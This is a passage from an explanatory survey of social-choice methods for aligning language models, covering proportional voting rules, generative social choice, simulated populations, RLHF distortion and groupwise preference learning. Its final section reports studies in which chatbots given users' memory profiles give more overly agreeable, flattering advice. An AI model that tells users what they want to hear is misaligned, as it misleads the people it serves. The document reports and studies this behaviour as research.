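Phragmén's rule gives every decision the same load, so a group could win 40% of the rounds and still lose all the important ones. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance. For example, a decision that matters five times as much as the others could create a load of 5 instead of 1.

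Suppose such a decision comes up in the fifth round of the emoji series. Winning it would take the six voters to (3 + 5)/6, or 1.33 each, and the four to (1 + 5)/4, or 1.5 each. The six now win this round, which they would have lost if it had carried the ordinary weight, and the four win the next four ordinary rounds in return. But somebody has to set the weights, and groups may disagree about what is important. Whoever sets the order of decisions has some power too, because the order can change the result.

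Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* that having a say matters apart from the value of the outcome. In a multi-agent bandit, a system repeatedly picks one of several options, everyone gets some reward from each pick, and the system learns the rewards as it goes. A person's decision share is the probability that the system picks their favourite. A policy is procedurally fair if it gives each of N people control of 1/N of the probability and puts each person's portion entirely on their favourites.

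In one of their examples, the first person gets a reward of 1 from option A and 0.99 from option B, while the second gets 0 from A and 1 from B. The Nash lottery always picks B. The first person then has a decision share of zero, so Caiata and colleagues count this outcome as unfair. Their own policy picks each option half the time, which raises the first person's average reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and lowers the second person's from 1 to 0.5.

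The loss is usually much smaller. In 7,776 simulated cases, procedurally fair policies achieved on average 97% of the highest possible total reward, and with real rankings from 50 people they achieved 90%. In support of equal voice, Caiata and colleagues cite a woman who left court angry after the judge dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her evidence. But she wanted a hearing, which is different from a fixed chance of getting one's favourite option. Decision shares are useful for detecting people who never get their first choice, but using them as a target can make one person much worse off for almost no benefit to another.

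### Harms that every option causes

Taking turns is harder to justify when the decisions distribute harms. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies choices in which every option harms somebody, such as where to put a landfill. It shows that the core does not work for these choices, because the core lets a group object whenever it would do better with only its own share of the probability. For a group with a 40% share, 40% of any burden is less than the whole burden, and the same reasoning would let every group object to every outcome.

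Cookson and colleagues propose two replacements. One limits the harm that an objecting group may impose on everyone else, but it can produce strange results. Suppose option A causes a harm of 1 to the first person and none to the second, while option B causes a harm of 0.5 to the first person and 1 to the second. Only choosing B every time passes the test, so the second person always bears the worst possible harm.

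The other replacement assumes that outsiders would respond in the way worst for the group. It guarantees each of n people at least a 1/n chance of their best outcome, but the rest of the probability can fall on their worst. This is weak protection in a large population, since with 100 people, someone could still face their worst outcome 99% of the time.

Stronger protection may be impossible. Suppose a content filter has three settings, and each wrongly blocks posts in a different pair of a platform's three dialects. However the platform mixes the settings, speakers of at least one dialect face wrongful blocks at least two-thirds of the time. Rotating evenly among the settings is the best the platform can do for the worst-off group.

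If a fourth setting wrongly blocked nobody, the platform should use it instead of rotating. Rotation makes sense only for harms that no option avoids and that are minor enough to even out over time. The theory assumes that suffering a harm twice as often is twice as bad, which is plausible for having a post blocked but not for being wrongly refused a kidney.

### Hiding support to save influence

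A rule that compensates voters for losing gives them a reason to pretend they lost. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) calls it free-riding when a voter falsely opposes an option that will win anyway.

Suppose ten raters all like the same response to one prompt, and on the next prompt five want X and five want Y. If everyone is honest, each rater carries 0.1 after the first prompt, and the second is a tie. If one supporter of Y pretends to dislike the popular response, it still wins, but the other nine raters carry 0.11 each. The level is then 0.29 for Y and 0.31 for X, so Y wins.

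Lackner and colleagues proved that free-riding can succeed under every rule in the two broad families they studied, except the one that maximises total approvals. PAV belongs to one of these families. Phragmén's rule does not, but the example shows it has the same weakness. More generally, Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule in this setting can prevent all gains from lying.

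Free-riding is also risky. When a rule decides issues one at a time, the extra influence can change an early decision in a way that leaves the free-rider worse off later. To work out whether free-riding will help, a voter must know everyone's votes on all the issues, and even then the calculation can be too hard for a computer. In simulations, free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk was significant.

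The danger depends on who votes. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) shows that honesty is the best strategy under many round-by-round rules if voters care only about the current decision. That may describe paid raters, who have little reason to plan ahead. A company or campaign group that votes on thousands of decisions has more reason to plan, and more data to predict the winners. Virtual democracy makes free-riding harder, because each person trains a model that votes for them instead of voting on each decision themselves. Someone who lied while training their model would also have it vote against popular options in close contests, where their honest vote could have changed the result.

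## Representing a population within one answer

When groups take turns, they share influence across many decisions, but a person who asks one question sees only one group's view. If the answer is long enough, a designer can divide it between the groups instead. In the example of car-free streets, a 100-word answer could give 50 words to the case for broad expansion, 30 to expansion with exemptions and 20 to keeping current access.

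Given a list of statements, voting rules for committees could select which ones to include in an answer that represents a population. But people's own comments may not include the statements that would represent them best. A language model can write new statements and predict how people would judge them.

### Writing the statements as well as choosing them

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, combined these two abilities with a voting rule. They start with n people who have described their opinions in their own words, and they want a slate of k statements. A language model answers two kinds of query:

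- A discriminative query predicts how highly one person would rate one statement.
- A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and produces the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible. If r is 1, the statement only has to suit one person. If r is the size of the set, it has to suit everyone.

The process then builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Generate the statement that n/k of the remaining people would all rate as highly as possible.
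2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the n/k people who rate it highest.
3. Set those people aside and repeat with the rest.

When k statements represent n people, each statement stands for n/k people, so with 100 people and five statements, each stands for 20. Fish and colleagues proved that the slate satisfies a guarantee they call balanced justified representation. Under this guarantee, no group of n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write.

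To prove this by contradiction, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or better, but all rate their assigned statements below 5. In the round when the process first set one of them aside, all 20 were still present, so that statement had at least 20 ratings of 5 or better. The process therefore picked a statement with at least 20 such ratings, and everyone it set aside in that round gave their assigned statement 5 or more, which contradicts the assumption.

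This argument requires perfect answers to both queries, and the generative query must include the opinions of everyone who remains, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if each generative query can cover only slightly fewer than n/k people, no process can provide the guarantee. But their worst cases involve very many statements that each appeal to an arbitrary handful of people. If opinions are more structured, for example varying along a few dimensions such as religious versus secular, random samples of people are enough. The samples need not grow with the population, though they grow steeply with the number of statements.

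### A trial on abortion policy

An earlier version of the paper covered how far chatbots should adapt to their users. The updated version reports an August 2024 trial in which 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

The researchers used GPT-4o for both queries. To test its predictions, they hid one of each person's ratings and had the model predict it. The predictions were off by 0.93 on average, and when two hidden ratings differed, the model ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o did poorly at identifying people who were likely to agree with one another, so the researchers grouped people with a clustering method and had the model write a statement for each cluster. They generated several statements per round and kept the one with the best predicted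 ratings.

Three of the five final statements were pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but favoured keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original opinions. For each set of five, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that maximised the average rating.

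| Result among 100 people | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Rated it "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row counts people who would all give a statement from the other slate a certain rating that none of them gives their own statement. It would take 20 such people to violate the guarantee, so neither slate came close, at least when compared with the other's five statements.

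These ratings came from people who had not supplied the original opinions, which makes the trial stronger evidence than a test that relies on simulated readers. The scores were high partly because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing everyone's ratings. The advantage over a single prompt was also small, and the trial covered only one topic, which is covered extensively in language models' training data.

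For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a further check in which participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a violation.

### Dividing words instead of statements

A fixed number of statements can be too few to cover a population's opinions. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) instead limit the total number of words. With 160 words and 80 people, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. A large, united group can therefore get a longer statement than a small one. The process first selects statements with enough supporters at the highest rating level, sets those supporters aside, and then lowers the level.

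Suppose nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth person holds the opposite. Ordinary justified representation would allow a slate that gives both opinions the same number of words. The balanced version requires nine-tenths of the words to go to the majority's opinion.

Boehmer and colleagues also worked out how the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. Suppose predicted ratings can be off by up to β levels, and a generated statement can fall up to δ levels short of the best possible one and have only a fraction γ as many supporters. A group then has a guaranteed claim only if it is 1/γ times the usual size and another statement would raise every member's rating by more than 2β + δ levels. If β is 1, δ is 0 and γ is 0.8, the group must be 1.25 times the usual size and every member must stand to gain more than two levels. On a six-point scale, that leaves many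 dissatisfied people without a claim. The researchers proved that no method can reduce the loss of 2β + δ levels in the worst case.

The researchers tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews, each from 80 patients, and on comments by 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. A separate GPT-4o prompt rated how well each person's assigned statement matched their views, from 1 to 6. PROSE averaged between 3.4 and 3.9, ahead of all four alternatives on every dataset, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. The researchers also used a sample of other statements to check the slates for violations. They found violations with 5% to 19% of those statements for PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 65% for slates from a single prompt that included everyone's opinions.

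No human rated these slates. The ratings from the prompt used to evaluate them also correlated relatively weakly with those from the prompt PROSE used to predict ratings, so at least one of the two prompts doesn't reliably predict what people think.

Producing one slate took 31 to 65 minutes and required GPT-4o to process roughly 10 to 25 million tokens (words or parts of words). That may be acceptable for a public consultation, but a chatbot has to answer in seconds.

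### Consulting simulated people

Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, propose a method that a chatbot could use during a conversation. Simulation-augmented generation (SAGE) relies on simulations, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as particular people would. When a user asks what someone ought to do or think, the system follows four steps:

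1. It picks a suitable population, such as the user's country, which the user may be able to change.
2. It chooses a few simulated members of that population.
3. It asks each of them for their view in their own words.
4. It combines their responses into one answer and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the answer is.

If a user asks whether military service should be mandatory, some simulated people might stress defence while others stress the years conscripts lose. Milli and colleagues argue that for questions without a correct answer, the main danger is that a model steers users towards a conclusion instead of helping them reach their own. Showing people what others think could also steer them, especially if the choice of population determines which view looks mainstream. Telling users which population the system consulted gives them a chance to notice this influence.

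*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies the second step, which it calls routing. A developer who builds 1,000 simulations might consult only ten per question to save time and money and leave room for the rest of the conversation, and those ten should represent everyone.

One standard for representation adapts proportional justified representation to responses that people value to different degrees. Suppose the system chooses ten responses and a group makes up 30% of the population, which entitles it to three. If everyone in the group values some omitted response at 0.8 or more, at least three of the chosen responses must each be worth 0.8 or more to someone in the group.

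A version of expanding approvals meets this standard. Each person again has a budget of 1, and each response again costs n/k. The rule gradually lowers a threshold instead of working down people's rankings, and people approve every response they value at or above the threshold. As soon as a response's approvers can jointly afford it, they buy it.

For example, suppose 100 people choose four of five responses about military service, so each response costs 25:

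- 50 people value three responses about defence, at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75.
- 30 people value a response about personal freedom at 0.7, and one about lost earnings at 0.4.
- 20 people value the response about lost earnings at 0.6.

Everyone values the remaining responses at less than 0.4.

| Threshold | Purchase | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | First defence response | The 50 have 25 |
| 0.8 | Second defence response | The 50 have nothing |
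| 0.7 | Personal freedom | The 30 have 5 |
| 0.4 | Lost earnings | Nobody has anything |

The third defence response has more supporters than the response about personal freedom and as many as the one about lost earnings, but its supporters have already used their share. The 20 people's combined share is too small to secure a place for the response about lost earnings, so that response gets a place only once the threshold is low enough for the 30 to contribute.

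### Choosing people before asking them

A system can query all 1,000 simulations and then apply the rule to their responses, but it would generate 1,000 responses to use only ten. Kraiczy and colleagues showed under what conditions it can choose the simulations first and query only those.

They represent each response as a direction in a shared space, and each person's preference on a given question as another direction. The value of a response to a person is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each simulation gives the response that its person would value most, that response points in the same direction as the person's preference, so the system can calculate the directions of all 1,000 responses before generating any. Because the rule uses only these angles, it selects the same ten people whether or not the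 system generates the responses.

In practice, developers don't know these preferences. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore train a cheaper model to predict the direction of each simulation's response from the question and a summary of the person. This leaves two sources of error. A simulation's response may differ from its person's preference by an angle of up to α, and the cheaper model may misjudge the direction of that response by up to η. Suppose an omitted response is within an angle β of every member of a group. Without errors, the group's share of the chosen responses must also each be within β of some member. With errors, the limit becomes

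β + 2α + 4η

If β is 20°, α is 10° and η is 5°, the limit is 60°. A group whose members all value an omitted response at 0.94 is then guaranteed only responses that some member values at 0.5. Each error is the maximum over all the simulations, so one badly simulated person can weaken the guarantee for everyone.

Nobody will simulate all eight billion people in the world, so the developer also needs to know how many are enough. For one question, a random sample of this size is sufficient:

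n = ln(2kN/δ) / (2ε²)

N is the size of the population, k is the number of responses, and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. ε is the extra share of the population that a group needs before the guarantee protects it. For eight billion people, with k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, the calculation is

ln(2 × 10 × 8,000,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.03²) = 28.8 / 0.0018 ≈ 16,000

The October 2026 version of the paper gives roughly 9,000 for this example, but that figure is for ε = 0.04. Population size makes little difference. For a country of 340 million people, the formula gives about 14,200.

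With ε = 0.03, a group needs 13% of the population to have a claim to one of ten responses, instead of 10%. Moving from the sample to the whole population also multiplies the angle by four, even if every simulation is perfect. A group within 10° of an omitted response is guaranteed a selected response within 40° of some member, which is worth at least 0.77 to that member. For a group within 20°, the limit is 80° and the guaranteed value falls to 0.17. The theorem therefore gives meaningful protection only to groups that agree very closely.

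### Tests on politics and personal advice

Kraiczy and colleagues tested their method on two sets of simulated people. For politics, they built 310 simulations of participants in a Remesh session about the 2024 US campus protests, using each person's demographic details, comments and votes. They had a model write 1,000 new questions on related subjects. For personal advice, they used simulations of people who comment on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly.

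The experiments compared the falling-threshold rule with choosing people at random and with k-means, a standard clustering method. All three methods chose people before querying them. A method passed on a question only if no group had a complaint. The falling-threshold rule passed more often than the other two on both datasets, for every slate size from three to ten. But all three passed less often as slates got larger, whereas querying everyone first and then applying the rule always passed.

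Kraiczy and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from the size of the groups. With three responses, only groups of at least a third of the population have a claim to representation, but with ten responses, a tenth is enough. A few wrong predictions matter more in a group of 31 people than in a group of 103. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

A slate can also pass the test while leaving out a sizeable minority. One question asked whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethics or politics when they invest. About 80% of the simulated people said yes. With four responses, a group needs 25% of the population to claim a place, so the opponents had no claim to one. K-means and random selection failed the test because they included opponents, which left too few places for supporters. A user who wants to know the main arguments might still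 prefer a slate that includes the opposition.

The researchers treated the simulations' responses as people's true preferences. The experiments therefore measure how well ten simulations represent a larger set of simulations, and provide no evidence about how well the simulations represent the people they simulate.

### How closely simulations match people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released in 2024 and since revised, Park, Zou and colleagues simulated each of 1,052 US adults. An AI system interviewed each person by voice for about two hours. Participants then completed several surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and repeated them two weeks later. The table shows how often different methods predicted people's first answers on the General Social Survey, using Claude Opus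 5.5 for the simulations.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The richest simulations came within seven points of people's own consistency. Training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised accuracy to 75.2%, though a chatbot would rarely have such data for a new question. An earlier version of the study led to a widely quoted accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure was a percentage of people's own consistency, not the share of answers that matched.

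Simulations based only on demographics are barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Giving everyone that answer is right 59.3% of the time even though it leaves out every minority answer, so accuracy is a poor measure of proportional representation.

Even random errors can distort shares, especially those of small groups. Suppose 10% of people oppose a policy, and each simulation has a 10% chance of reporting the opposite of its person's view. The simulations would show 18% opposition, with 9% coming from real opponents and 9% from supporters whose simulations were wrong. If 40% opposed the policy, the same error rate would give 42%.

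Actual errors also follow patterns. Park and colleagues found that demographic simulations made people's answers too similar and tied their attitudes too closely to ideology. Adding interviews and surveys reduced the excess similarity by 57% and the excess link to ideology by 60%. The remaining errors would still make unusual opinions look more ordinary and people with mixed views look like typical partisans, which is a serious problem for a system meant to show the spread of opinion.

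*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports less favourable results from 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms. Each simulation had access to one person's previous answers to over 500 questions. On average, its responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with that person's, and they were only modestly more accurate than those of the same language model without personal information. These results are hard to compare directly with those of Park and colleagues' revised study, because the models were older and the outcomes more varied.

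Proportional representation may not require accurate simulations of individuals if errors cancel out within groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its simulated distributions of groups' answers to held-out survey questions were off by about 4.5 percentage points on average. Assuming that every group answered like its country as a whole gave an error of 5.6 points. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing the national split, and the simulations added modest information about how groups differ from it.

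### Voting on every word

Models that represent different groups could also generate a single text together. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A system can average the models' probabilities, weighting each model by its group's share of the population, and draw the next token from the result. This usually requires models with the same vocabulary of tokens, although *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) describes a method that does not.

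Drawing each token in proportion to group size doesn't produce a text that represents the groups proportionally. Suppose the text so far is "Military service should be", and the majority's model continues with "compulsory" and the minority's with "voluntary". Whichever word the system draws, one of the models then has to continue a sentence that contradicts its group's view. If the system drew a position independently for each of five sentences, with 60/40 odds, 91% of texts would argue for both positions without acknowledging the conflict.

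A single odd word can also make the rest of an answer worse, because the model generates each new token from all the text before it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that with a 3% chance of an implausible token at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. Mixing models may add to this risk, since a word that fits one group's argument can be out of place in another's. Mixing also takes a lot of compute, because with ten groups, ten models have to run for every token.

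Using larger units of text avoids some of these problems. In *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing* (2025), participants propose whole paragraphs and vote on them. Each paragraph can be coherent because it has a single author, but the voting rule returns an unordered set of paragraphs that someone still has to turn into a document.

### One statement for everyone

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, keep the token-by-token approach but start from complete statements. They represent each person by a language model with that person's views, and measure a statement's value to each person by the probability that that person's model would write it. Their method lists all possible statements up to a certain length and finds the Nash lottery over them, which is in the core.

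The method then converts this lottery into a rule for choosing tokens. At each step, the probability of a token is

total probability of the statements that continue with this token / total probability of the statements that begin with the text so far

Suppose the lottery gives a 60% chance to "Service should be compulsory for everyone" and a 40% chance to "Service should be voluntary and well paid". The first three words are certain, and the fourth is "compulsory" 60% of the time. After "compulsory", the next word is always "for", because only the first statement is still possible. The system therefore never mixes the two statements, and it produces each with exactly the probability the lottery gives it.

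The difficulty is the number of possible statements. Blair and Larson tested the core guarantee on artificial preferences with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which gives 81 statements. No group could do better with its share of the probability, but some groups could when statements were drawn uniformly or total value was maximised. With three options at each of 50 steps, there would be about 7 × 10²³ statements, far too many to list.

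If organisers want a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for one that is as good as possible for the person it suits least. In their comparison, this search produced statements that fitted the worst-served person's model better than those from several alternatives, including the Habermas Machine. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes the Habermas Machine as using language models to write statements that people with different views may all endorse.

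Like other rules that put the worst-off first, this search does not account for how many people hold each view. It also compares probabilities between people's models. If one person's model spreads its probability over many phrasings, it gives every statement a low score, and the search will favour that person for reasons unrelated to their opinion. A consensus statement is useful for a group that has to issue a joint declaration, but it can hide the disagreement that a slate would show to a reader who wants to know what the population thinks.

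### Training a model to list several views

Training can also teach one model to present several views without using simulations. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) starts from a list of reference perspectives on each situation. During training, the model writes a list of perspectives and a summary, and a smaller model matches the list against the references. The reward depends mainly on how many references the list covers and how distinct its items are. Each reference can match only one item, so the model isn't rewarded twice for the same view.

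A model with three billion parameters scored 27.2 on a test of coverage when the researchers prompted it to give several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. Broadening answers this way takes little compute, because only one small model has to run. But the reference perspectives came from a dataset that a machine generated and people then reviewed, so the test doesn't measure whether the answers cover what a real population thinks.

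The reward also counts every perspective equally, so covering a view that 2% of people hold earns as much as covering one that 60% hold. Weighting the perspectives by support would not fully fix this, because the model could still earn most of the reward by covering the most popular views and omitting the least popular. To make the space given to each view proportional, the reward would have to compare the view's share of the text with its share of the population.

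### From the slate to the final answer

The last step of SAGE has the same problem. The rule may select ten responses in the right proportions, but the user reads only the answer a language model writes from them. Kraiczy and colleagues' guarantee covers only the slate, and they leave this last step to future work.

Suppose six of the ten responses favour mandatory service and four oppose it. A model that removes repetition might write one paragraph for each side, making a 60/40 split look like a tie. Or it might call mandatory service the general view and add the objections in a final sentence. This is a realistic concern because *Modular Pluralism* lost about half of its community models' comments at this stage.

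Researchers could test this step by itself by giving a model slates on the same question with splits of 5 to 5, 6 to 4 and 8 to 2, then checking whether readers of the final answers can tell which split produced each one. A developer could avoid most of the problem by showing the slate directly, as Fish and colleagues did, or by requiring the answer to state how many responses took each side. The answer would still have to say that those numbers describe simulated people.

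## Personalised assistants and the people their answers affect

Dividing influence matters most when everybody has to accept the same output. A chatbot with user accounts can answer each person differently, so it may satisfy people who disagree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example. Half of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. A lottery that picks A with probability x gives the first half an average value of x and the second half 1 − x, so the average across all users is 1/2 for any x. If the system can tell the two groups apart and gives each its preferred response, the average is 1.

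In this example, nothing is left to divide among users. In practice, however, the system has only limited data from which to learn what each user wants, pleasing users may not serve them well, and some answers affect people other than the user.

### Why comparisons hide how much people care

A pairwise comparison shows which response a person prefers, but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss this causes. They assume that each person values each response at between 0 and 1, and they calculate

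highest achievable average value / average value under the training method

A method's distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio across all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the satisfaction they could have had.

Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values two responses at u and v picks the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(u − v)), where β measures how reliably choices follow value and is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF. At β = 2, a person picks a response worth 1 over a worthless one 88% of the time, and one worth 0.1 over a worthless one 55% of the time.

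Now suppose 11.6% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 88.4% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A is worth 0.116 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.088. But the small group's strong preference exactly offsets the large group's weak one, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with each other, so the comparison data can't be used to identify A. If there are many responses, any method will almost always pick one of the others, even though A's average value is 1.31 times as high.

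Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

NLHF, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves exactly this figure.

| β | Picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Picks a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 |
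| 2 | 88% | 55% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 60% | 2.07 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 73% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices make the problem worse. When people choose inconsistently between responses they like almost equally, a close split in their choices shows that the preference is weak. If they always pick the response they like better, a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

The guarantee for NLHF follows from a single inequality. Let ℓ = [1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2]/β. For any two values u and v between 0 and 1,

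probability of picking the first − 1/2 ≤ β × (u/4 − ℓ × v)

Let u be a person's value for NLHF's response and v their value for the best policy's response. The best policy cannot beat NLHF on average, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. The average of u/4 is therefore at least ℓ times the average of v, so the distortion is at most 1/(4ℓ), the formula above.

RLHF can have higher distortion than NLHF. Without a penalty, its distortion is at most the square of NLHF's, or 1.72 at β = 2. When the policy has to stay close to a reference model, Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β. Most comparisons in those cases involve a response that the reference model almost never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) later showed that RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model if the training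 data match the model's own outputs, and that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

Low distortion doesn't protect minorities. When 60% of people value only A and 40% value only B, NLHF always gives A. This yields the highest possible average utility, so NLHF has the best possible distortion even though the 40% get nothing.

### A guarantee for every group

Brodkey and colleagues apply the same measure within each group, comparing what its members get with the best single lottery for that group. By this standard, NLHF's distortion for the 40% is infinite.

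If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately on each. But a user may be both over 60 and a coffee expert, and can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination as its own group soon becomes impractical, since 20 overlapping groups can produce over a million combinations, most with hardly any data. Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF) avoids this:

1. Keep one lottery and one weight for each group.
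2. When a user arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups they belong to, using the weights.
3. Ask the user to compare two responses.
4. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery towards the winner. Raise the group's weight if its lottery favoured the winner more than the mixture did, and lower it if the reverse is true.
5. After training, give each user the average, over all rounds, of the mixtures for someone with their memberships.

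With enough comparisons, each group's distortion is no higher than the best possible distortion for a whole population. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite, and the policy is free to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

One comparison per user is enough, but the developer must list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, in training and in use. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups and quickly as the smallest group shrinks. For example, with four responses and six groups, the formula requires about 1.9 million comparisons, all on the same prompt, to guarantee with 95% confidence that no single lottery beats the policy by more than 55% to 45% within a group that makes up 10% of users.

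In tests, the method did well with far less data. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings. Every lottery had to stay fairly close to an equal split, so no coffee could get more than about 73% of the probability. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

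| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A score of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of what its best lottery would have provided, and 1.08 means about 93%. But serving coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of GLHF's advantage over NLHF came from avoiding harm that NLHF caused. The two methods that treated everyone alike raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random serving would have. Random choice did badly on the question about the sky because two of the six answers were wrong.

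In these tests, the simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher. The worst-case guarantee gives no bound in that case, because the lowest possible distortion grows without limit as β rises. GLHF still did better than NLHF in the coffee test when choices were noisier, scoring 1.09 against 1.27 at β = 4. The researchers used their judgement to pick the coffee groups after looking at part of the data, so the groups may suit the method better than ones a developer would choose without seeing any data.

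### Mistaken identity, flattery and echo chambers

A system that doesn't know a user's group may guess it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) found that language models infer users' demographics from stereotypical cues in conversation. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity. The researchers could largely correct this by adjusting the model's internal representation to match what the user had said.

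If the system misidentifies 20% of users in the example with two types, the average falls from 1 to 0.8, which still beats the 0.5 from any lottery. But if the errors come from stereotypes, the same atypical people get 0 every time, while an even lottery would have given them 0.5. It is therefore safer to ask users what they want than to guess their type.

A system with detailed information about a user can also serve them badly by telling them what they want to hear. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US college students, then generated personal advice with and without that history. Adding a memory profile, which summarises what a system has learned about a user, increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made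 no significant difference for GPT 5.1. In the two models tested on political explanations, the answers moved towards a participant's views only when the model could infer those views accurately.

Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. The study used 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, each suited to a particular synthetic user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, while another user's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so personalisation need not increase inappropriate agreement much.

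How a system stores and uses memories also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a smaller increase, of 2.4 to 3.5 points, when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. They suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems cause more flattery than giving the model the earlier chats, and that much of the increase arises when the system extracts memories from those chats. It proposes storing the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, or a summary of the whole exchange.

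Users don't always prefer the more agreeable response. In the Community Alignment data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative in 15.8% of comparisons and less agreeable in 14.3%, with the rest tied. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable response, while voters on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, clearly favoured the more agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two projects may have collected different kinds of judgement. Community Alignment recruited people in several countries to study diverse values, whereas Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the response they like.

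In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk to assistants with assigned opinions and personalities. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Companies competing for users therefore have a reason to build echo chambers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which people using a language model for search sought out one-sided information even when the model was neutral.

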